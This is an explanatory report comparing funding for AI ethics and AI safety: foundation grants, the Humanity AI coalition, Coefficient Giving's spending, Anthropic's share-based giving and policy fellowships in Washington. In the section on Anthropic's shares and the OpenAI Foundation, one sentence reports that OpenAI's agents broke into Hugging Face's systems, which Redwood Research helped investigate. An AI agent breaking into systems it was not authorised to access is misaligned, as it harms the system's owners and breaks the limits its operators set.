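Ford Foundation's *General Support* and MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* show that DAIR's later grants are also for its running costs. Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) announced an earlier grant to DAIR and $300,000 for Black in AI, a network of Black researchers that Gebru co-founded.

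| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | MacArthur Foundation | $45,000 | 2019, 6 months |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | $212,000 | May 2019 – April 2020 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | MacArthur Foundation | $25,000 | 2020, 2 months |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | $121,330 | May 2020 – April 2021 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | $78,670 | August 2020 – July 2021 |
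| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | $570,000 | April 2021 – March 2026 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Heising-Simons Foundation | $400,000 | Granted 2023 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | $1,330,000 | July 2023 – June 2026 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | $710,144 | September 2025 – August 2027 |
| DAIR | Rockefeller Foundation | Nearly $200,000 | Announced March 2022 |
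| DAIR | Ford Foundation | $1,100,000 | October 2023 – September 2025 |
| DAIR | Ford Foundation | $1,250,000 | January 2025 – September 2026 |
| DAIR | MacArthur Foundation | $800,000 | 2025, 22 months |
| AI for the People | Ford Foundation | $300,000 | April 2021 – March 2023 |

Ford's six grants to the League total $3.02 million over eight years and four months, or about $360,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's launch grant to CSET was worth $11 million a year, about 30 times as much.

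The table is incomplete. The MacArthur Foundation made further awards to DAIR and the League between 2021 and 2023, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid in 2020 for a platform where people could report harm from algorithms, but neither page gives the amounts. In July 2023 The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at least $1.9 million in support for the League from five foundations. The table includes $1.05 million in grants from those foundations up to then, so at least $850,000 is missing.

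These grants are hard to trace partly because young groups often receive money through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that accepts grants for projects without charitable status. Ford's money for the League has gone to four sponsors in turn: YarnLabs, New Venture Fund, Code for Science and Society, and Allied Media Projects. Anyone who searches only for the League as a grantee will miss it. Ford's two grants in 2020 total exactly $200,000, which suggests that Ford split one commitment when the League changed sponsors.

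DAIR began the same way, according to Code for Science and Society's *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S*. Rockefeller Foundation's *Code for Science & Society* lists another $500,000 to that sponsor in 2023 for using AI and satellite images to study the legacy of apartheid in South Africa. The record doesn't name DAIR, but DAIR has a project on that subject and is the likely recipient.

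### From the 2023 pledge to Humanity AI

In November 2023 Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. The ten were Ford, MacArthur, Open Society, Omidyar Network, Mozilla, Kapor, Packard, Heising-Simons, Democracy Fund and the Wallace Global Fund. Their priorities included democracy and rights, workers, and holding AI companies to account.

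A larger pledge followed in October 2025, when ten foundations launched Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. Six had also made the 2023 pledge: Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar Network, Mozilla, Kapor and Packard. The other four were the Doris Duke Foundation, the Lumina Foundation, the Mellon Foundation and the Siegel Family Endowment. Omidyar Network and MacArthur chair the coalition, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025).

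The change in members moved the coalition towards culture and education. Mellon and Doris Duke are large funders of the arts, and Lumina works on education after high school. Open Society and Democracy Fund, whose work is closer to rights and elections, are not among the founders. Adding the two pledges together could overstate the total, because a foundation that made both could count some of the same grants towards each.

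Humanity AI funds work in five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The MacArthur Foundation's examples of security issues are driverless cars and automated credit decisions, which are mostly present harms. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) reported that each member has to make grants in at least one area. A foundation can therefore meet its obligation by funding only museums or universities, and no work on AI law.

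The coalition spends money in two ways. Members make "aligned" grants from their own budgets, and they also pay into a pooled fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. The fund's first grants came in May 2026, and Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) gives most of the details:

- **Policy and research, $3 million.** AI Now, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Council on Foreign Relations, DAIR, the Partnership on AI and TechEquity received $500,000 each.
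- **AI Civics, $3 million.** Data & Society leads this programme with the Digital Public Library of America. It will bring communities together in libraries to discuss how they want AI to be used.
- **Art, journalism and higher education, $1.5 million.** Kinfolk Tech, the Pulitzer Center and Student Defense received $500,000 each.
- **An open call, $10 million.** Humanity AI kept this money for applicants it would choose later.

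These sums come to $17.5 million. Mellon names 11 organisations, but Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* counts 12, so the remaining $500,000 of the first $18 million probably went to a twelfth. On this count, about a sixth of the $18 million went to organisations that mainly do research or advocacy on AI policy. This definition is generous because it includes the Partnership on AI, a forum in which AI companies take part.

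The open call could raise the policy share somewhat. Humanity AI (2026) limited it to education, labour and the economy, and the humanities, arts and culture. The call left out democracy and security but invited work on rules for AI within the subjects it covered. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) gives the example of workers organising for enforceable workplace standards. It excludes projects that are mainly research, so a policy institute would need to work with a community that sets the agenda. Grants run from $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years, so the $10 million could fund between 10 and 133 projects. Applications closed on 21 October 2026, and Humanity AI does not appear to have named any winners by early December.

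### How much of the money is new?

The MacArthur Foundation describes the pledge as more than $500 million in "new investments", and it has announced $10 million in aligned grants. Those grants and the pooled fund's $18 million total $28 million, less than 6% of the pledge. Other members have presumably made aligned grants too, so the true figure would be higher. Even so, the coalition was slow to start, with no executive director until July 2026, when Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026) announced Goldberg's appointment. She had spent eight years at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds free and open-source technology.

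A grant may be called "new" only because it is recent. Ford approved its latest grant to the Algorithmic Justice League in the month Humanity AI began, but it had supported the League since 2019 and might well have renewed the funding anyway. If Ford counts this grant towards its share, the coalition's total rises by $710,144, but the League may be no better off than it would have been without the pledge. Working out how much the pledge has added would require each member's spending on AI before October 2025 and a list of the grants it now counts, and the coalition's announcements include neither.

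Private foundations in the US must pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year, and many plan their spending around that figure, so if Ford gives more to AI ethics, another of its programmes is more likely to lose money than an AI safety group is. Projects that use AI also compete for philanthropic money. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and others promised $1 billion over 15 years for AI tools to help public defenders, parole officers and social workers. That is twice what Humanity AI has pledged, but spread over a period three times as long. Lucy Bernholz, who directs Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that foundations were wrong to push charities into adopting AI and should pay for safety testing first.

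### European money

The closest European counterpart to Humanity AI is the European AI & Society Fund, which began in 2020 as the European Artificial Intelligence Fund. It pools money from European foundations, such as Germany's Robert Bosch Stiftung, and American-linked ones, including Open Society and Mozilla. The fund started while the European Union was preparing its AI Act, and it helped groups with experience in privacy, consumer protection or disability rights take part in the debate. Many of these groups had never employed anyone to work on AI.

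European groups are therefore exposed to decisions that donors make elsewhere. In 2023 Open Society announced that it would end much of its work inside the European Union, which was serious for digital-rights organisations that had relied on its support. Public money can fill only some of the gap. In May 2026 Britain's National Lottery Community Fund launched a £3 million programme to track how AI affects local communities and to pay for tools those communities design, according to UK Community Foundations' *£3m to help communities shape the future of AI* (2026). The programme is aimed at communities rather than at groups that lobby over legislation.

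### Pressure on rights groups since 2025

American groups have faced a hostile federal government since January 2025. In April 2025, the National Science Foundation, which funded Data & Society from 2020 to 2022, began cancelling research grants on diversity and misinformation. Those subjects overlap with AI ethics, so the cuts removed a source of funding for studies of biased systems. The government was also undoing its own rules on AI at the time, which increased the same researchers' workload.

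The Trump administration also targeted the foundations. In August 2025 President Trump called for racketeering charges against George Soros and his son. The next month the Justice Department told prosecutors to draft plans to investigate Open Society, and Vice-President JD Vance criticised the tax treatment of Open Society and Ford. The accusations concerned protest and political violence, which Open Society denied funding. They had nothing to do with AI, but a successful case would still have cut off AI grantees along with everyone else.

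In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have reduced what the largest foundations can give by raising the tax on their investment income from 1.39% to 10%. A foundation earning $500 million in a year would have paid $50 million instead of about $7 million. The Senate dropped the increase.

Ford kept funding AI ethics. In October 2025, weeks after Vance's remarks, it approved the League's latest grant and gave $400,000 to the Center on Race and Digital Justice, which works openly on civil rights. Open Society had announced a reorganisation and large staff cuts in 2023, before Trump returned to office, so its absence from Humanity AI is not good evidence of intimidation.

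Expiring grants may be a more immediate problem for the smaller groups than political attacks. If each Ford grant to the League is spread evenly over its term, Ford's support fell from about $910,000 a year in early 2026, when three grants overlapped, to about $355,000 a year in July, after two of them had ended. DAIR's second Ford grant ended in September 2026. Its two Ford grants had provided about $780,000 a year, so the $500,000 it received from Humanity AI would cover less than eight months of that funding.

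## Do the two sides draw on the same donors?

The two sides mostly draw on different donors. Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and Jaan Tallinn fund AI safety, while the Ford and MacArthur foundations and their partners fund AI ethics. Few donors give large sums to both. AI safety has much more money, but that alone doesn't show that it took any from AI ethics. The gap is hard to measure, especially for policy work.

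### Ten to one, with corrections

Humanity AI has pledged $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than ten times that annual average.

In *Closing the Gap*, the blogger bradleclerc overstates the pledge's relative size by describing it as about four times Open Philanthropy's annual spending on AI safety. The pledge covers five years, and the comparison uses an estimate of about $130 million for 2025, while Coefficient Giving reports $351 million.

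The ten-to-one ratio also depends on when grants are counted. Coefficient Giving counts a grant in full when it commits the money, even if the recipient will spend it over several years. Redwood Research's $70 million is for two years and Epoch AI's $68 million is for three, so the two grants provide about $58 million a year. If all of the $1 billion were spread over two to three years, it would come to between $330 million and $500 million a year, or three to five times Humanity AI's annual average. This correction matters only while commitments are rising fast, because a funder that committed $1 billion every year would soon be paying out that much each year.

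Neither total covers its whole field. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists other safety funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $530 million, excluding the OpenAI Foundation. Some of that money is counted twice because these funders also give through one another. On the ethics side, the pledge leaves out Open Society, the ACLU's members and anything the ten foundations spend on AI outside the coalition. The $100 million is also only the pledge's annual average, and the grants announced so far fall well short of it.

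Funding for policy work can only be estimated within a wide range. Coefficient Giving gave $157 million to technical safety research in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. That leaves $194 million of the $351 million for everything else, including security, training and new organisations, so policy probably received much less than that. Manifund, a grantmaking platform, found only $324.3 million in the public database for Coefficient Giving's whole AI fund, which would reduce the upper limit to $167 million. The lower limit is $11 million a year, from the latest grants to three think tanks. About a sixth of Humanity AI's first $18 million went to policy organisations, and the same share of $100 million a year would be about $17 million.

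| Basis | Coefficient Giving, per year | Humanity AI, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline totals | Over $1 billion | $100 million | 10 to 1 |
| 2026 commitments spread over 2–3 years | $330–500 million | $100 million | 3–5 to 1 |
| Policy: ceiling for 2025 | $194 million | $17 million | 11 to 1 |
| Policy: illustrative middle figure | $50 million | $17 million | 3 to 1 |
| Policy: three think tanks only | $11 million | $17 million | 0.6 to 1 |

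The figure based on three think tanks is certainly too low. A ratio of about three to one seems more plausible than ten to one, but nobody outside these funders can calculate it properly. The ratio is likely to grow as Coefficient Giving's new US policy team starts making grants.

### Where would the money have gone instead?

Open Philanthropy once funded work close to civil rights. Between 2015 and 2021 it gave well over $100 million for criminal justice reform in the US, which overlaps with AI ethics where police and courts use algorithms. This is the best evidence that Moskovitz and Tuna might have funded AI ethics. But Open Philanthropy spun the programme off as a separate organisation, Just Impact, more than a year before concern about extinction surged in 2023, because it had concluded that its money could do more good in global health.

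Coefficient Giving still tries to divide money among causes so that an extra dollar does about as much good in one as in another, and it acknowledges "some zero-sum budget decisions" between its funds. AI safety competes for that money with malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and economic growth, among other causes. In July 2026, GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced Coefficient Giving's $1 billion commitment to one of these causes. A malaria charity is therefore more likely than the Algorithmic Justice League to have lost money to AI safety, though even that is hard to argue while nearly every fund's budget is rising.

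Open Philanthropy chose its AI governance grants for their relevance to "transformative AI", meaning systems powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It said that relatively few people in AI governance shared this focus. If its staff had stopped believing in such systems, they would probably have cut the AI budget rather than moved the money to work on problems like biased hiring software.

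Tallinn's giving is even narrower. His Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86% of its 2025 money to AI and 7% to biological risks, according to *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area*, an analysis of the 89 organisations the fund chose. If he lost interest in AI, he would be more likely to fund pandemic prevention than civil rights.

On the other side, Ford has shown no sign of wanting to fund alignment research. MacArthur is less clear-cut. It was a leading funder of work on nuclear risk until it wound that programme down in 2023, so it has no objection in principle to funding work on catastrophic risks. But its new AI money is going elsewhere. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* also announced the foundation's own programme, AI Opportunity, on who creates, uses and benefits from AI, with a focus on work and the economy. A civil-rights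 group seeking MacArthur's support is more likely to compete for money with that programme than with an alignment laboratory.

All this applies to donors who have already decided what they care about. Someone who has just become rich and has a general worry about AI might be open to funding either field, and the two could compete for that person's money.

### Donors and grantees in common

Omidyar Network is the clearest case of a donor with ties to both sides. It co-chairs Humanity AI, and in 2024 it took an ownership stake in Anthropic, whose founders came to AI out of concern about safety. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Omidyar Network said it wanted to help the company keep its ethical commitments. Omidyar Network and Open Philanthropy have also both funded EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory with an annual budget of under $3 million that studies how AI systems make decisions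 and maintains open training data. Mozilla, another member of Humanity AI, has worked with EleutherAI on standards for such data.

In October 2023, the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn both contributed to the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up to pay outside researchers to test advanced models. Funders from both sides have also supported TechCongress, a fellowship that places technologists in congressional offices.

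Encode, an advocacy group that has taken money from both sides, began in AI ethics. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, while in high school in California, to oppose Proposition 25. The ballot measure would have replaced cash bail with computer-generated scores estimating whether a defendant would commit another crime or fail to appear in court. Critics argue that such scores carry racial bias from old police and court records into decisions about who stays in jail. Voters rejected the measure that November.

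By 2023 Encode had taken up catastrophic risks too, and published a joint letter with the Future of Life Institute calling for rules on both current and future harms. It then became a main backer of two California bills on catastrophic risk, SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. During the negotiations over SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. bradleclerc reports that OpenAI asked for Encode's funding sources and its communications about the bill.

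Encode still campaigns on present harms such as deepfakes, and it is now much larger than the student group that fought Proposition 25. But staff working on SB 53 can't spend the same hours on bail risk scores, so someone who thinks bail algorithms are more urgent could say that one cause has displaced the other within Encode. Without a breakdown of its budget by subject, we can't tell whether Encode spends more or less time on present harms than before.

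These overlaps are small compared with the funding that goes to each side separately, and bradleclerc argues that the separation sustains itself. When one camp criticises the other, he says, it is also telling its own donors why its work deserves the next grant, while research that combines the two fields struggles to find funding. His example is a project that would look inside a language model to study how it encodes racial bias. The project would fit none of the 21 research directions in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical proposals, and Humanity AI does not mention research of this kind in any of its five areas.

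The incentive is believable, but he doesn't name a project that both sides turned down. EleutherAI and the grant from Tallinn's fund to Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab are counterexamples. If he is right, having separate donors mainly harms work that belongs to both fields. Separate donors also keep each field from losing its money to the other.

### Ethics grants before and after spring 2023

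Concern about extinction from AI rose sharply between March and May 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter and the heads of the leading AI companies then signed a one-sentence warning. If this concern drew money away from AI ethics, the field's established funders might have given less when they renewed their grants. Before then, Ford and MacArthur had made grants of at least $200,000 to three prominent ethics groups, forming five pairs of funder and group. For each pair, the table compares the last such grant with the next one, dividing each by its length.

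| Funder and recipient | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 a year (2021) | $443,000 a year (2023) |
| Ford to DAIR | $333,000 a year (2021) | $550,000 a year (2023) |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $100,000 a year (2021) | $175,000 a year (2023) |
| MacArthur to DAIR | $500,000 a year (2021) | $436,000 a year (2025) |
| Ford to AI for the People | $150,000 a year (2021) | No later grant on record |

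Funding rose for three of the five groups, which rules out a general collapse but little else. If each group independently had an even chance of an increase, at least three would see one half the time. The groups are also among the best known in the field, and funders who were cutting back would probably have started with lesser-known ones.

The timing also makes it hard to tell whether the extinction debate affected funding. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of the 2023 awards may reflect decisions made before the open letter, and MacArthur's grant to AI for the People may predate it. By then, ChatGPT had also made every kind of AI work more attractive to donors. Without the debate, Ford might have given DAIR the same $550,000 a year, or it might have given $700,000.

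The ten foundations' pledge of more than $200 million in November 2023 is weak evidence for the same reason. It came after the surge, so the surge didn't stop foundations from spending on present harms. Some of them may have acted because the debate had drawn wide press coverage to AI, or because they feared that AI safety was setting the agenda. In either case, concern about catastrophe would have brought money to AI ethics, but the timing of the pledge isn't enough to show that this happened.

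### Does one appeal take money from another?

Economists have better data on ordinary donors. In *Lift and Shift* (2022), Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm followed donors in Britain through national disaster appeals. The appeals increased total donations. Donations to other charities also rose at first and dipped later, so the appeals changed the timing of those donations more than the amount.

Deryugina and Marx reached a similar conclusion for the US in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (2021), which used tax data to study giving after deadly tornadoes. Households more than 20 miles from a tornado's path gave more after it struck, and charities in their areas did not lose donations. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a loss of more than about 16 cents for each extra dollar given.

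Larger donors may behave differently. *Does One Charitable Contribution Come at the Expense of Another?* (Reinstein, 2011) used repeated surveys of American households and found signs that when people who gave a lot gave more than usual to one kind of charity, they tended to give less to others.

A household can pay for an extra gift by spending less on itself, which is how a disaster appeal can raise total giving. A foundation has no such spending to cut, so a new grant has to come out of another programme unless the foundation draws down its endowment. Ford therefore probably differs from the small donors in these studies even more than Reinstein's large givers do. Moskovitz and Tuna fall somewhere in between, because they intend to give away most of their fortune and can choose to do it faster.

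The research on disaster appeals is more relevant to groups with many small supporters. When news about AI alarms people, the ACLU may gain members without any other charity losing them. The comparison is still loose, because a disaster appeal lasts for weeks and the argument over AI has gone on for years.

### Anthropic's shares and the OpenAI Foundation

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and much of the resulting wealth may go to charity. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources:

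- **The company's Public Benefit Fund** holds 5% of Anthropic's shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half.
- **Employees** have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares from the company, both at a price of $95. Anthropic gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for one to newer staff.
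- **The seven founders** have promised 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company's filing calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

Little of this money is available yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until late that year for some of theirs. The money can also stay for years in donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for paying a charity.

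At the price on 23 November, the employees' pledges and matches were worth about $70 billion. Even one per cent of that, $700 million, would transform either field. Humanity AI would take seven years to spend that much at its average rate.

AI safety groups have an advantage because many of these donors know their work and some have ties to effective altruism. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes Coefficient Giving as well placed to direct the new money. But the donors' priorities are still uncertain, and charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are also seeking their money.

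The Public Benefit Fund could suit AI ethics better. Anthropic says that much of its safety research will stay inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving, possibly including work on AI's effect on jobs (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Jobs are also one of Humanity AI's five areas. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so a workers' group might get money to study layoffs but not to campaign for a law against them.

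The OpenAI Foundation already pays for both kinds of work. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, and can appoint the company's board. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* commits it to investing at least $1 billion over a year in areas including medical research, jobs and "AI resilience". AI resilience covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of models and AI's effects on young people, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that about $250 million will go to AI safety in 2026.

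OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 non-profits in community services, the arts and local journalism, five times as much as Humanity AI's open call. Grantees may use the money as they like and don't have to adopt any AI product. An alignment laboratory and a local newspaper can now both depend on the same foundation for money, which was hardly ever true of Ford or Open Philanthropy.

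Stan describes AI safety as dependent on AI companies' share prices, and that dependence could now affect both fields. Redwood Research, for example, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI didn't pay for Redwood's grant, but AI fortunes may pay for later ones. A law that hurt Anthropic's profits could therefore shrink the budgets of the groups that had campaigned for it. Share prices vary widely even without a new law. Between 19 and 23 November, the estimated value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the matches fell by $12 billion, 24 times Humanity AI's pledge.

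Some funders have tried to limit their financial ties to AI companies. Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times. By default, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures now donate any shares they acquire in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep their policy funding independent, according to Manifund. These arrangements remove the funder's financial interest in a company, but a grantee's next donor may be an Anthropic employee with most of their wealth in its shares.

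AI ethics groups may find this money harder to accept. DAIR was founded to be independent of the big technology companies, and a grant from a fund that Anthropic owns would be hard to reconcile with that aim. A gift from an individual employee might be easier to defend, though the money would come from the same shares. If AI safety groups accept such gifts and AI ethics groups refuse them, the funding gap between the fields will widen without either taking money from the other.

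## How does foundation money become staff and access in Washington?

Foundations reach policymakers in Washington mainly by paying for specialists. Congress employs few people with technical training, so outside organisations pay fellows to work in its offices for a year or two. Foundations also fund think tanks, whose researchers testify at hearings, brief officials and sometimes draft policy. AI safety donors have spent heavily on both. AI ethics researchers had their best access under President Biden, when several of them got government jobs.

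### How fellows get into an office

Policy fellowships long predate the dispute over AI. The sponsors listed in the U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) include societies of chemists, nutritionists and child psychiatrists. Fellows in Congress work under its ethics rules. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets outside organizations pay the salaries of some federal agency officials, according to Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024).

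A foundation can fund the institution that government staff come from without paying for their government jobs. Ben Buchanan, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, came from CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy had paid to launch. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, hired him after moving to the White House himself. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

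When Open Philanthropy advertised its own technology fellowship in 2021, it told applicants that fellows in Congress would research policy, prepare for hearings, educate members and draft legislation. After a few weeks of training, they would have to find an office that wanted them. This was unlikely to be difficult, since TechCongress, an older programme, had received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020. In 2019, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had 100 offices interested in 30 congressional fellows.

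Those figures weaken the idea that AI safety fellows take posts from people who would have worked on present harms. More offices want a specialist than there are specialists available, so a civil-rights foundation could fund more fellows without displacing anyone.

### Horizon, TechCongress and the AAAS

Open Philanthropy's fellowship became a separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, in 2022. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, explains in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that when he recruited staff for CSET, he found people who understood the technology risky to hire because they had no policy experience. Most fellows at that time earned $105,000 a year.

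Open Philanthropy provided $2,869,940 for the first 15 fellows, or about $191,000 each, including the programme's other costs. Only two fellows went to Congress. Three went to federal agencies and ten to think tanks and other non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group that Humanity AI now funds.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows by early 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. Over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government, according to its *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Paying a fellow's salary for two years can therefore affect who works on AI policy long after the fellowship ends.

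Public records identify only some of Horizon's donors. Tax filings for 2022 to 2024 show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this, or 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage donor-advised funds, so the filings don't show whose money it was. Horizon says it refuses donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes.

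TechCongress has stricter funding rules. It takes no corporate money and lets no donor provide more than 20% of its budget, according to one of its job listings. It started in 2015 at the think tank New America, with support from the Knight Foundation, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship* (2021). It has since placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress, according to Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. Horizon has given TechCongress $240,000 and the AAAS $150,000, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

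TechCongress's *Where They're Serving* describes the work of its 15 fellows for 2026, which often concerns present harms. Seven fellows list privacy, consumer protection, surveillance or the future of work among their subjects, and all of them work for Democrats. Three others work for Republicans on export controls, semiconductors or AI for national security. No fellow lists catastrophic risk by name, though export controls matter to many people in AI safety.

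The AAAS brought industry money into the Senate in 2023, when it set up a "rapid response" group of six AI fellows with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, according to *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023). It recruited quickly; Kiri Wagstaff, who advised Senator Mark Kelly, interviewed on 15 August, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington on 30 August (Wagstaff, 2026, slides). Another member of the group came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute close to AI safety.

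Senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds were among those whose offices took these fellows, according to Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023). Both also had a Horizon fellow that autumn, so even the offices with the most influence over AI law could take fellows from more than one programme.

### Politico's investigation

Horizon was little known until October 2023, when Politico published Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon found Horizon fellows working for Heinrich, Rounds and Todd Young, the main allies of Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI. Photographs showed at least two fellows at a closed Senate meeting on AI.

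Bordelon also suggested that this network was pushing Congress to focus on catastrophic risks and away from rules that large AI companies would dislike. His evidence was mostly the judgement of critics. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. Bordelon did not trace any provision in a bill to a fellow, and some placements had little to do with catastrophic risks from AI. Young's fellow was focused on biotechnology, and the one at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act.

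Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. He argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, and pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where the money came from, and he wanted full disclosure.

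Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not choose which offices fellows worked in. He didn't answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the organization had played no active role in selecting, training or placing fellows. He also denied that its donors or grantees were acting for profit, arguing that rules aimed at the most advanced models would impose costs on OpenAI and Anthropic that smaller developers would escape.

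Levine's argument about costs is open to dispute, because a rich company can afford a licence more easily than a new one can. But the claim that Moskovitz was trying to make money is weak, because he had promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Stretton's objection doesn't depend on profit, though, because Open Philanthropy made clear that it wanted the government to act on catastrophic risks, and that is itself a policy interest.

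The dispute over screening is harder to settle. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they did not test applicants' beliefs about long-term risk. A document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in "global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. Even without a test, an advertisement of that kind can lead to like-minded fellows, because it appeals most to people who already share the funder's concerns.

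### RAND's drafts

The best-documented case of influence comes from a think tank rather than a fellow. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, wrote a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI and told contacts at the Omidyar Network that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked them not to post it publicly online because, RAND said, it wasn't final. Omidyar now co-chairs Humanity AI, so Alstott was lobbying a funder from the other camp as well as Congress.

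Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley included licensing in the framework they published that September. Alstott's proposal may have encouraged them, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also asked Congress to require licences. The framework did not become law.

RAND had more success with the White House. Politico reported that RAND staff gave officials "substantial" written drafts for Biden's executive order on AI, especially the section on the safety of powerful models. Senator Ted Cruz cited this reporting in a letter to RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He added that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed it. RAND's spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

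The letter is hostile, and much of it accuses the Biden administration of censorship. The six matching recommendations are also weak evidence, because officials could have got the same ideas elsewhere. Written drafts are much stronger evidence, because they show RAND supplying wording while officials were still deciding what the order would say. According to Liberty Nation, a conservative site, one AI researcher told Politico that this had turned RAND from a source of technical assistance into an "influence operation". DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports RAND's defence that sharing its research with policymakers is its purpose.

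Open Philanthropy's money does not fully explain this access. Officials already knew Matheny, by then RAND's president, and Alstott because both had worked in the Biden White House.

### Could anyone show that a fellow changed a bill?

Showing that a fellow shaped a bill would require dated drafts in which a provision first appears after the fellow starts work, and evidence that the member of Congress would not have added it anyway. The second is harder to get, because offices tend to choose fellows who know about subjects the member already cares about. Heinrich, for example, co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, about three years before Open Philanthropy paid for a fellow in his office, so his later work on AI can't simply be credited to the fellow.

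Because more offices want fellows than get them, researchers could compare the bills from offices that got a fellow with those from offices that wanted one but didn't get one. Fellows choose among their offers, so this would not be a true experiment, but researchers would learn more from it than from a list of placements.

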